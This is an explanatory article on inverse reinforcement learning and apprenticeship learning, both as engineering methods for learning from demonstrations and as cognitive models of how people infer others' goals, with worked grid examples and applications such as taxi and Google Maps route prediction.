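# Inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning as models of how people infer goals

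## Reading a goal from an action

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. Engineers developed it, along with the related imitation learning and apprenticeship learning, so that a machine could learn a task by watching someone perform it. Cognitive scientists then adapted the same mathematics to describe theory of mind, the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. Both fields distinguish an observer, who watches and infers, from an agent, who acts. Researchers dispute whether human observers do anything like what the mathematics describes.

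A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) lists three explanations a bystander might consider. She may be taking an erratic route to her original destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one. A mailbox where she turned would make the errand more likely, but her movements alone fit all three explanations.

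Ordinary actions are ambiguous too. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, imagine a friend in a kitchen pouring water from a bottle into a cup. The friend might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or have a drink, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone. They call this an inverse problem, one in which the evidence does not determine its cause. Vision poses a similar problem, since infinitely many arrangements of objects could produce the same flat image on the retina. The visual system relies on assumptions that are usually but not always true, such as that light comes from above. An observer of actions also needs assumptions, and the most important one here is that agents choose sensibly.

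### A planner on a small grid

To make that assumption precise, modellers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the effects of those actions, and the rewards. The reward function gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it, and a cost is a negative reward. MDPs can describe many kinds of situation. In Baker and colleagues' golf example, the state includes the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, the effect depends partly on luck, and each stroke has a cost of 1.

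A room of nine squares is enough to show the reasoning. It has a door in one corner and a window in another.

| Door | | Window |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| | | |
| | Start | |

The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and cannot walk through the walls. Each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the agent is at the start and its goal is the door, going up has a value of −3, because the door is then two moves away. Going left also has a value of −3. Going right has a value of −5 because it leads away from the door.

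A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A perfectly rational agent's policy would never include the step to the right, but real people dither and take odd turnings. Modellers allow for this with softmax choice, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more probable:

π(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b, g))

Here π is the policy, s the state, a the action, g the goal and Q the value of the action. The sum runs over every action b available in that state. The parameter β describes how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, poor actions become very unlikely. With β at 1, the first move of the person who wants the door is up with probability 0.47, left with 0.47 and right with 0.06.

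So far the reasoning runs from goal to action. Bayes' rule reverses it:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave each goal before seeing anything. The term before it is the product of the softmax policy's probabilities for each step the agent took. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to add up to 1.

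Suppose the observer starts by thinking the door and the window are equally likely goals, and the agent goes up. That step serves both goals equally well, so the observer learns nothing about which one the agent wants. The agent then goes left from the middle square. This step has a value of −2 if the agent wants the door and −4 if it wants the window, so it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable if the agent wants the door. The observer's probability for the door rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

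The 88 per cent figure depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. If nine in ten people who cross this room go to the window, the same two steps raise the probability of the door only to 45 per cent. If the observer starts from even odds again but thinks the agent careless, with β at 0.2, the figure is 60 per cent; with β at 3 it is above 99. A goal missing from the observer's list never gets any probability, so if the person were going to straighten a picture on the left-hand wall, this calculation could not discover it. The same difficulty arises with the running woman. An observer can explain her turn as noise by assuming a low β, but can consider the other two explanations only if the list includes changes of goal and stops along the way.

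*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same components: a prior over goals, a softmax policy and Bayes' rule. It infers the agent's beliefs together with its goal.

### Triangles, chess computers and infants

Psychologists had evidence of this habit long before they modelled it mathematically. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story. The exception wrote of shapes entering a rectangle, but even she ended up calling the large triangle "he". They told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons.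 Half of this group saw two men fighting over a woman, and 35 described the large triangle in words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Because of that instruction, only the first group's answers show how readily people interpret the shapes this way unprompted.

Heider and Simmel's most relevant result came from a third group, who watched the film in reverse. In one scene, the small triangle and the disc moved behind the large triangle. Four viewers saw them chasing it, and five saw it leading them. Viewers who saw a chase described the large triangle as timid, cautious or in the wrong. Those who saw it leading described it as a bully or, in one case, a businessman showing off a house. Nine viewers is a very small sample, but Bayes' rule would produce this pattern if people had different priors. Heider and Simmel made the point without using probabilities, writing that "we cannot read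 off the motivation from the movements themselves."

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the missing assumption, which is that the agent is rational. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Tracing its physics is hopeless in practice, and even the designers of the best machines could no longer predict the moves from the program. The third way is to ask which move would be most rational given the computer's goals and information, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. To apply it, according to *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. This reasoning goes from mind to action, and Baker and colleagues present inverse planning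 as the same principle run in reverse.

Dennett also noted that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent had not heard, did not know or wanted something else, and question its rationality only later. On the grid, that would mean revising the goal before lowering β. He offered this as an observation about everyday life, without experimental evidence.

Experiments with infants suggest that the assumption that others choose sensibly appears very early. Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes a 1995 study in which 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. In one test film the small circle made its familiar jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight across, a movement the infants had never seen. The infants looked longer at the jump, which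 researchers take as a sign of surprise. A control group had watched the same jump with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. Those infants looked equally long at the two test films, so a preference for watching jumps cannot explain the result.

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, explain such findings by a "principle of rational action", under which the infant expects an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. They call this the teleological stance and argue that it requires no idea of beliefs or desires, only the ability to relate an action, an end state and the physical constraints. In terms of the grid, the infant is an observer who counts moves and expects a high β. However, looking times indicate only which film surprised the infants, without giving anything like a probability, and an infant who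 merely expected the shortest path would pass the 1995 test. Experiments that vary effort or danger provide evidence against this narrower rule. For example, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, found that 12- to 15-month-olds expected an animated agent to minimise the danger of its jumps.

### What an observer can take from a demonstration

An observer might learn a person's goal from their action, but might also learn what to do or what the world is like. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents the goal as a reward function, what to do as a policy, and the world as states and the effects of actions.

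Csibra and Gergely give examples from a kitchen. In one, a friend operates an unfamiliar machine and coffee comes out. The observer, who already knew why people make coffee, learns what the machine is for and a way to make coffee. In another, the friend pours hot coffee from one cup to another, washes the empty cup in cold water, pours the coffee back and repeats this several times. The observer already knows all the movements and learns their purpose, which is to cool the coffee without diluting it.

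Infants can apparently learn about the world in this way too. Gergely describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds saw the small circle jump on its way to the large one while a screen hid the space beneath it. When the screen lifted, they looked longer if there was no obstacle, suggesting that they had inferred one from the jump. In a companion experiment, a large ball followed a small one out of view, and the infants looked longer when the large ball later failed to catch it, as if they had inferred that it was chasing the small one. In each case the infants could see two of the three elements (action, goal and constraint) and inferred the third. The inference is much less reliable when two are missing. An adult who sees someone take a detour through the nine-square room may not be able to tell whether the person is avoiding a hidden obstacle or running an extra errand.

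Knowing the goal also transfers better to new starting points than memorising the actions. The memorised sequence "up, left, up" reaches the door from the usual start, but from the bottom left corner it runs into the wall at the second step. An observer who knows that the door was the goal can plan a new route from there. If the observer always starts from the same place, memorising works just as well and avoids the work of planning.

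### Machines that perform and models that err

Engineers and psychologists use this mathematics for different purposes. Engineers mostly want a machine that performs well. Apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng devised, uses IRL to find a policy that does about as well as the expert's, and a wrong guess about what the expert wants does no harm if the policy performs well. The robotics paper *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a method for imitation from a few demonstrations that infers the intent behind them as a Python program, including subgoals, ordering conventions and physical constraints. The program succeeds if the robot can then do the task.

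Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, write that an engineer needs a model of human decisions to be accurate and to carry over to new situations, but may care much less about the mechanism. They give the example of a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. On a later set of more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory, although a mixture of the classic theories matched it and reached high accuracy far faster. An engineer with enough data could use the network without knowing why people chose as they did, but a psychologist would still want an explanation.

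For a psychologist, a good model of goal inference makes the same judgements as people, including their frequent errors. Heider and Simmel asked which features of their film produced which interpretation. They did not ask whether the interpretations were correct, because the cardboard triangles in the film had no goals. Baker and colleagues objected that earlier computer models based on rational choice had never been compared with human judgements, and they ran such a comparison using animated figures in simple mazes.

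The objection that people are not rational matters more for some purposes than others. Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of rationality is false, citing the many violations that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. This is a serious problem for a machine that has to infer people's wishes from their choices, but much less of one for a psychological model, which needs only that observers *expect* others to be roughly rational. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers may well expect this even where it is wrong, just as people's intuitive physics is simpler than real physics.

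There are three main views of what people do when they observe someone acting. The first is that they invert a planner, meaning that they have a model of how agents choose, something like the softmax planner on the grid, and use it to infer the goal from the action. The second is that they copy some or all of what the agent did, often without settling what it was for. The third is that they can learn to predict others from experience of many agents, without a built-in planner. Suppose an observer has watched someone walk to the door several times from the usual start, and now finds that person in the bottom left corner. An observer who inverts a planner will predict two steps straight up. One who copies the old route from that corner will go up and then left into the wall. The prediction of an observer who relies on learning will depend on the cases they have learned from, and researchers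 disagree about how many cases they would need.

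## How engineers learn from demonstrations

The simplest way to learn a task from demonstrations is to copy the expert's actions without working out what they are for. Engineers call this behaviour cloning. They record each state the expert passed through and the action the expert took there, then fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind used to train programs to label photographs, and it needs neither a reward function nor a planner.

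A cloned policy works well in situations like those in the recordings, but it tends to drift out of them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why. A policy's actions help determine its next state, whereas a program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far left. The car is now in a part of the lane where the expert never drove, so the recordings contain no example of how to steer back, and the next action is likely to be worse.

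The number of errors therefore grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action once in a thousand steps while in familiar states, and gets every step wrong after its first error. It will make about 5 errors on average over 100 steps, and about 19 over 200. If it could recover at once from each error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and colleagues show that if a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some tasks the excess does grow with the square of T.

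Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples of how to recover from mistakes. The expert performs the task, and the engineer fits a first policy to the recordings. That policy then performs the task while the expert says what they would have done in each state it reaches. The engineer adds these answers to the recordings, fits a new policy to the whole collection, and repeats the process. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. DAgger beat earlier methods on both games.

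With DAgger, the excess cost grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On an open road u is small, because a good driver soon corrects a swerve. Beside a cliff, one wrong action can add as much cost as all the remaining steps together, and DAgger loses its advantage over behaviour cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise proves that, in the worst case, a learner that can question the expert does no better than a behaviour cloner.

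Like the memorised route in the nine-square room, cloning also works poorly in new situations. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas IRL looks for the properties of the route that made the turn worthwhile.

### From actions to rewards

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the idea of recovering an objective from behaviour to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who posed a version for control systems in 1964. Stuart Russell introduced the idea to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In his formulation, an observer must find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour in various circumstances, measurements of what the agent sensed, and a model of the environment.

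According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell suggested that IRL could provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. Andrew Ng and Russell repeated the idea in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which gave the first IRL algorithms. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote this as one of the 2000 paper's two motivations; the other was to build agents that behave successfully.

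In these proposals, the person or animal is the agent, and the observer is a scientist who wants to know its goals. A biologist might use IRL to find out how a foraging animal weighs food against danger. Baker and colleagues went further with inverse planning, proposing that ordinary people do something like IRL when they watch each other.

Ng and Russell began with a condition that any candidate reward function must satisfy, which Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the definition of an optimal policy. Suppose rewards depend only on the state. The agent then receives the same reward now whichever action it takes, so the actions differ only in where they lead. If the agent is optimal and takes action a* in state s, then for every other action a:

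Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s′ is a possible next state, P is the probability of reaching it, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from there. In words, the agent's action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those any other action would lead to.

A reward of zero in every state always meets this condition, because every V is then zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. In the nine-square room, the all-zero reward is consistent with both taking the direct route to the door and walking in circles, since an agent with no preferences has no reason to avoid either. Many less trivial rewards also fit any given policy, and researchers have since worked out formally how far behaviour can narrow them down. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide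 margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, but the preference for wide margins is the engineer's choice and isn't derived from the data.

### Matching the expert's averages

Four years later, Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from an expert without determining which reward was correct. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses the example of highway driving, in which a driver balances a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, lane preferences and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could put numbers on these trade-offs. In practice, they say, engineers adjust a reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right.

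They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each feature φ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, a property of the state such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The engineer supplies the features but not their weights w, which express how much each property matters. If the true reward depends on something the features leave out, performance falls by an amount that depends on the size of the missing part.

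A policy's feature expectations are the total amount of each feature it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations earn equal expected reward whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are at most ε apart, their expected rewards also differ by at most ε, as long as the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than 1. An apprentice who matches the expert's feature expectations therefore does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, even without knowing the weights.

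The algorithm builds up a set of policies until some mixture of them comes close enough to the expert:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert most clearly outperforms all the policies found so far. This is the IRL step, a guess at what the expert wants.
3. If the expert's advantage is at most ε, stop.
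4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

At the end, an engineer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the apprentice can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each attempt and following it throughout.

In a small example of the mixing, an expert takes five steps, one on grass and four on road. Without a discount factor, the feature expectations are counts of the steps on each surface.

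| | Steps on grass | Steps on road |
|---|:-:|:-:|
| Expert | 1 | 4 |
| Policy one | 4 | 1 |
| Policy two | 0 | 5 |
| Policy one a quarter of the time, policy two otherwise | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the algorithm starts with policy one. Compared with the expert, this policy spends three steps too many on grass and three too few on road, so the IRL step estimates a negative reward for grass and a positive reward for road. The best policy under that estimate is policy two, which stays on the road for all five steps. Using policy one a quarter of the time and policy two otherwise gives an average of 1 step on grass and 4 on road. The algorithm stops because these averages match the expert's.

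Matching the expert's average number of steps on road and grass guarantees the apprentice the same average reward, whatever each surface is worth. If a step on road is worth 1 and a step on grass −2, the expert earns 2 and the apprentice's mixture of policies averages 2. If grass is worth 2 instead, both earn 6 on average. Yet the apprentice never behaves like the expert, because on any one attempt it spends either four steps on grass or none, while the expert spends one.

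The algorithm has not found the expert's reward either. Its last estimate was that grass is bad, which would make the expert's one step on grass a mistake. The only weights that make the expert optimal in this example give grass and road the same value, which makes every five-step route equally good. An observer could not tell from either set of weights why the expert crossed the grass once.

Abbeel and Ng are explicit that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. They do prove that it stops after a limited number of rounds, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also prove that the following number of demonstrations is enough to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ:

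m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.99, a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. That number is enough even in the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares in which only a few regions carried a reward. A simple cloner repeated the expert's action in any square the demonstrations covered, and moved at random elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while the cloner needed many more. The comparison favoured IRL because the algorithm started with a model of how actions moved the agent around the grid, and because the true reward had exactly the form the algorithm assumed.

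In the driving experiment, a car travelled along a simulated highway at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, and could change lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. Abbeel or Ng drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of learning for each style, they chose a policy by inspection.

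The learned policies resembled all five styles. The nice demonstrator and the policy learned from it both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane; the demonstrator never collided, and the policy almost never did. The nasty policy matched its demonstrator less closely, spending 32 per cent of the time in the middle lane against the demonstrator's 47, although the two collided at similar rates. The weights mostly made sense. Collisions had a negative weight for the nice driver and a large positive one for the nasty driver. But the weight was also slightly positive for a driver who kept to the middle lane and merely ignored other cars. Since nobody had specified a true reward for any style, Abbeel and Ng could judge success only by eye and by comparing feature expectations.

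Engineers later applied IRL to a real remote-controlled helicopter. According to Arora and Doshi, the engineers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train the helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

### A probability for every reward

An observer who wants to know the agent's goal, and not merely to perform as well as the agent, needs to keep track of the alternatives. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed giving each possible reward function a probability instead of choosing one. Their formula is Bayes' rule with softmax choice:

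P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, b, R))]

The product Π runs over the observed steps, and Q* is the value of an action under reward function R. The rest is the same as in the nine-square room, except that Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the observer's confidence that the agent can choose well.

The prior P(R) describes which rewards the observer considers plausible. If most states probably don't matter, the prior can favour rewards near zero. If the agent probably has a destination, it can favour a high reward in a few states and a low one elsewhere. Ng and Russell's method relies on a prior without stating it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the method gives the same answer as their own when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the prior is of a type that favours rewards near zero, and the observer keeps only the most probable reward.

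There are too many reward functions to check individually, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through them. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward, compares how well the old and new rewards explain the actions, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on the comparison. Over many steps it visits each region in proportion to its probability. An apprentice that must act while still uncertain about the reward can plan for the average of the visited rewards, which they proved minimises its expected loss. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect agents, their method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's did.

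Baker and colleagues' inverse planning closely resembles this method. The calculation in the nine-square room was Bayesian IRL with only two reward functions, one for the door and one for the window. That restriction makes the inference much easier, because two steps are enough to favour one of two goals but provide little evidence about the value of all nine squares.

### The least committed explanation

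Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and addressed its ambiguity. Many different mixtures of policies can match the expert's averages, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. It matches the expert's averages while committing to as little else as possible. If the effects of actions are certain, it has this form:

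P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z(w)

Here f is the total of each feature along the path, w is the set of feature weights, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

To learn the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess, computes the average features of the paths it predicts, and compares them with the expert's. If the predicted paths cross more grass than the expert's, it lowers the weight on grass. It repeats this until the averages match. When each action has only one possible outcome, this procedure finds the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

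Suppose the grass and road example has six routes, one for each number of steps on grass from zero to five. The maximum entropy distribution that averages one step on grass gives them probabilities of about 48, 25, 14, 7, 4 and 2 per cent, in that order. Each extra step on grass multiplies a route's probability by 0.53. This behaviour is more plausible than that of an apprentice who takes either four steps on grass or none, and the method gives definite weights, with grass somewhat worse than road. However, the expert's route, which has one step on grass, gets a probability of only 25 per cent. The algorithm uses only the averages, so it cannot distinguish an expert who always takes one step on grass from one who varies between none and several.

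Maximum entropy IRL applies softmax to whole paths, whereas Bayesian IRL applies it to each action. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first fork, one road leads straight to B and the other later splits into two routes. If the driver chooses action by action, the two roads look equally good, so the single route has a probability of 50 per cent and the other two have 25 per cent each. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, equally good routes can therefore differ in probability because of where the forks are. The softmax planner from the nine-square room has this property too, as do models of people that use the same formula.

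Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum entropy method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from the start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77 per cent for the action-by-action model and 72 per cent for choosing the fastest route. It matched at least nine-tenths of the driver's route on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 50 and 43 per cent for the other two. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, and the rest from the maximum entropy formula.

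The same model can also infer where a driver is going. Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers' preferences among roads do not depend on the destination, so the same weights apply to every trip. An observer who has seen the first part of a route can calculate how probable it would be for each possible destination, then use Bayes' rule to find how probable each destination is. This is the door and window problem on the scale of a city, with preferences among roads learned from data instead of assumed.

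### The same formula in economics

Economists had been using nearly the same mathematics since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. They estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions to predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under those taxes, then used the results to simulate a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax.

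In these models the agent never makes a mistake. Each action has an ordinary reward, which depends on what the economist can observe, and a private one, which only the agent knows. The agent picks the action with the highest total. If the private rewards follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the choices look to the observer exactly like softmax choice:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / σ)

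The parameter σ is the spread of the private rewards, and 1/σ has the same role as β. Rawat and Rust show that this model is mathematically equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL, a version that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010 to properly handle actions with uncertain effects.

The value Q also includes future private rewards. An agent who may later have a private reason to prefer one road over another does better with more roads to choose from. In the example with three routes, this raises the value of the road that splits in two just enough that the agent takes it with probability two-thirds, and each route again has a probability of one-third.

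Although their equations agree, Bayesian IRL and the economists' model explain an odd action differently. Suppose a person heading for the door of the nine-square room steps to the right. Bayesian IRL treats the step as a lapse. In the economists' model, the person had a good reason that the observer could not see, such as a wet patch on the floor. The formula alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation, but an observer who accepts the first will think less of the person's judgement, while one who accepts the second will look for the hidden reason.

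### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now use these methods mostly as foundations for larger systems. They first replaced the weighted sum of hand-chosen features, using neural networks to compute the reward from about 2015. Other methods train two networks against each other, one to act and one to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, works this way. It produces a policy but not a reward that can be reused elsewhere.

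Justin Fu and colleagues adapted the approach in 2018 to separate the reward from the effects of the environment. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu's team disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The policy from the earlier method failed completely, but the robot could retrain with the reward learned by the new method and develop a new way of crawling. This is strong evidence that a reward can transfer to conditions in which a policy fails. However, the team's proof that the method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, holds only if actions have deterministic effects and the reward depends on the state alone.

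The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. They report that its model has 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips. The road network has 200 million states, and the reward depends on factors such as travel time, distance, road surface and road type. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports that the share of driving trips on which the suggested route exactly matched the traveller's rose from 43 per cent with a hand-designed reward to 50 per cent with the learned one, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For two-wheelers the relative gain was 24 per cent. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some may have been following the app's suggestions instead of their own preferences.

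Google's engineers had a practical reason to learn a reward rather than a policy. A policy must specify what to do at each location for each destination, and with 200 million of each, the number of combinations is enormous. A reward needs only one number for each possible move between road segments. The engineers can compute these numbers once, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route whenever someone asks for directions.

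The Google Maps study also compared the older methods by treating them as settings of one algorithm. The algorithm assumes that a driver chooses with some randomness for a fixed number of steps, then follows the best route. With no random steps it reduces to a margin method descended from Ng and Russell's, with one step to Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited steps to maximum entropy IRL. On driving trips in a set of cities, and with the richest reward model, these versions matched 46.8, 49.9 and 50.1 per cent of routes exactly. The best intermediate setting matched 50.3 per cent, but only 45.5 per cent when the reward model was a simple weighted sum of features. Allowing for some randomness helped, but its exact form mattered much less than how the model represented what drivers care about.

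Some recent work avoids the inverse problem. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes models that score a robot's progress on a task directly from observations of the robot. Engineers can use such a score to evaluate an attempt that looks nothing like the demonstration, without having to explain why the demonstrator acted as they did.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still aims to recover rewards but drops the fixed assumption about how agents choose. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and training a model to map behaviour to reward. A consistent bias in the agent is then less of a problem, because the model can learn from examples how that bias affects the agent's actions. The drawback is that someone has to know the agent's rewards on the training tasks.

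## The view that people run a planner in reverse

Engineers usually apply IRL to many demonstrations, but people often have to judge what a stranger wants from a few seconds of movement. In 2005, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* that people do this by inverse planning, using the same softmax planner and Bayes' rule as the observer in the nine-square room.

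Baker and colleagues argued that earlier accounts were each incomplete. In Gergely and Csibra's account, infants expect efficient planning but infer goals by deduction, which doesn't allow for degrees of confidence. A statistical model of imitation by Rao, Shon and Meltzoff gave probabilities, but its observer learned from examples which actions go with which goal, so it needed many observations and could not adapt if someone moved a wall. IRL combined planning and statistics, and Baker and colleagues thought it was perhaps the closest to human reasoning. However, they objected that it let the agent want almost anything, whereas the desires people attribute to each other usually concern an object or another agent, sometimes with a subgoal or a preferred route.

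Four things changed when IRL became a model of people:

| | Typical IRL in engineering | Inverse planning as a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer does not know | A reward for every state, or a weight for every feature | Which of a few goals the agent has |
| Form of the answer | One reward function | A probability for each goal |
| Evidence | Many demonstrations | Usually one path, often unfinished |
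| Test of success | How well the learned policy performs | How closely the model matches human judgements |

As in the nine-square room, the small set of goals makes it possible to learn from so little evidence. In the main experiments (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), the agent moved around a 17-by-9 grid of squares with three marked goals. Giving every square its own reward would mean estimating up to 153 numbers. Baker and colleagues instead fixed everything in the reward function except the goal in advance. Each move reduces the reward in proportion to its length until the agent reaches its goal. They also assumed that the agent knows the whole maze. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, later dropped that assumption and inferred what the agent believes and has seen along with what it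 wants.

The table has exceptions. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 engineering method infers a full probability distribution over rewards, and people in some psychological experiments saw up to four paths.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose an agent is heading for either A or B, and the observer considers the two goals equally likely. At each step the agent can take one of two actions, one better for reaching A and the other for reaching B. The better action for the agent's goal is always worth 2 units more than the other. With β at 1, an agent who wants A takes the step favouring A with probability 0.88, and an agent who wants B takes it with probability 0.12. One step favouring A therefore raises the observer's probability for A from 50 to 88 per cent, just as the step to the left did for the door in the nine-square room.

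After a second such step, the probability of A is:

(0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.98

If the observer thinks the agent is less reliable, with β at 0.5, the first step raises the probability only to 0.73 and the second raises it to 0.88. Two steps by this agent therefore provide as much evidence as one step by the more reliable agent.

This calculation gives old and recent steps equal weight, and a step favouring B exactly cancels one favouring A. If the agent takes two steps towards A and then one towards B, the probability of A is still 88 per cent. Many observers would instead suspect that the agent had changed its mind.

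### Four ways to explain a change of direction

The 2009 article compares four models, three of which correspond to the explanations for the woman who turns and runs back down the street.

- **M1** assumes one fixed goal. It can explain a detour only as noise.
- **M2** assumes that the goal can change. After each step there is some chance that the agent switches to another goal.
- **M3** assumes that the agent may have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit on the way to its final goal. The subgoal can be any square in the maze.
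- **H**, for heuristic, uses only the latest movement. It assumes that the agent probably wants whatever it has just moved towards.

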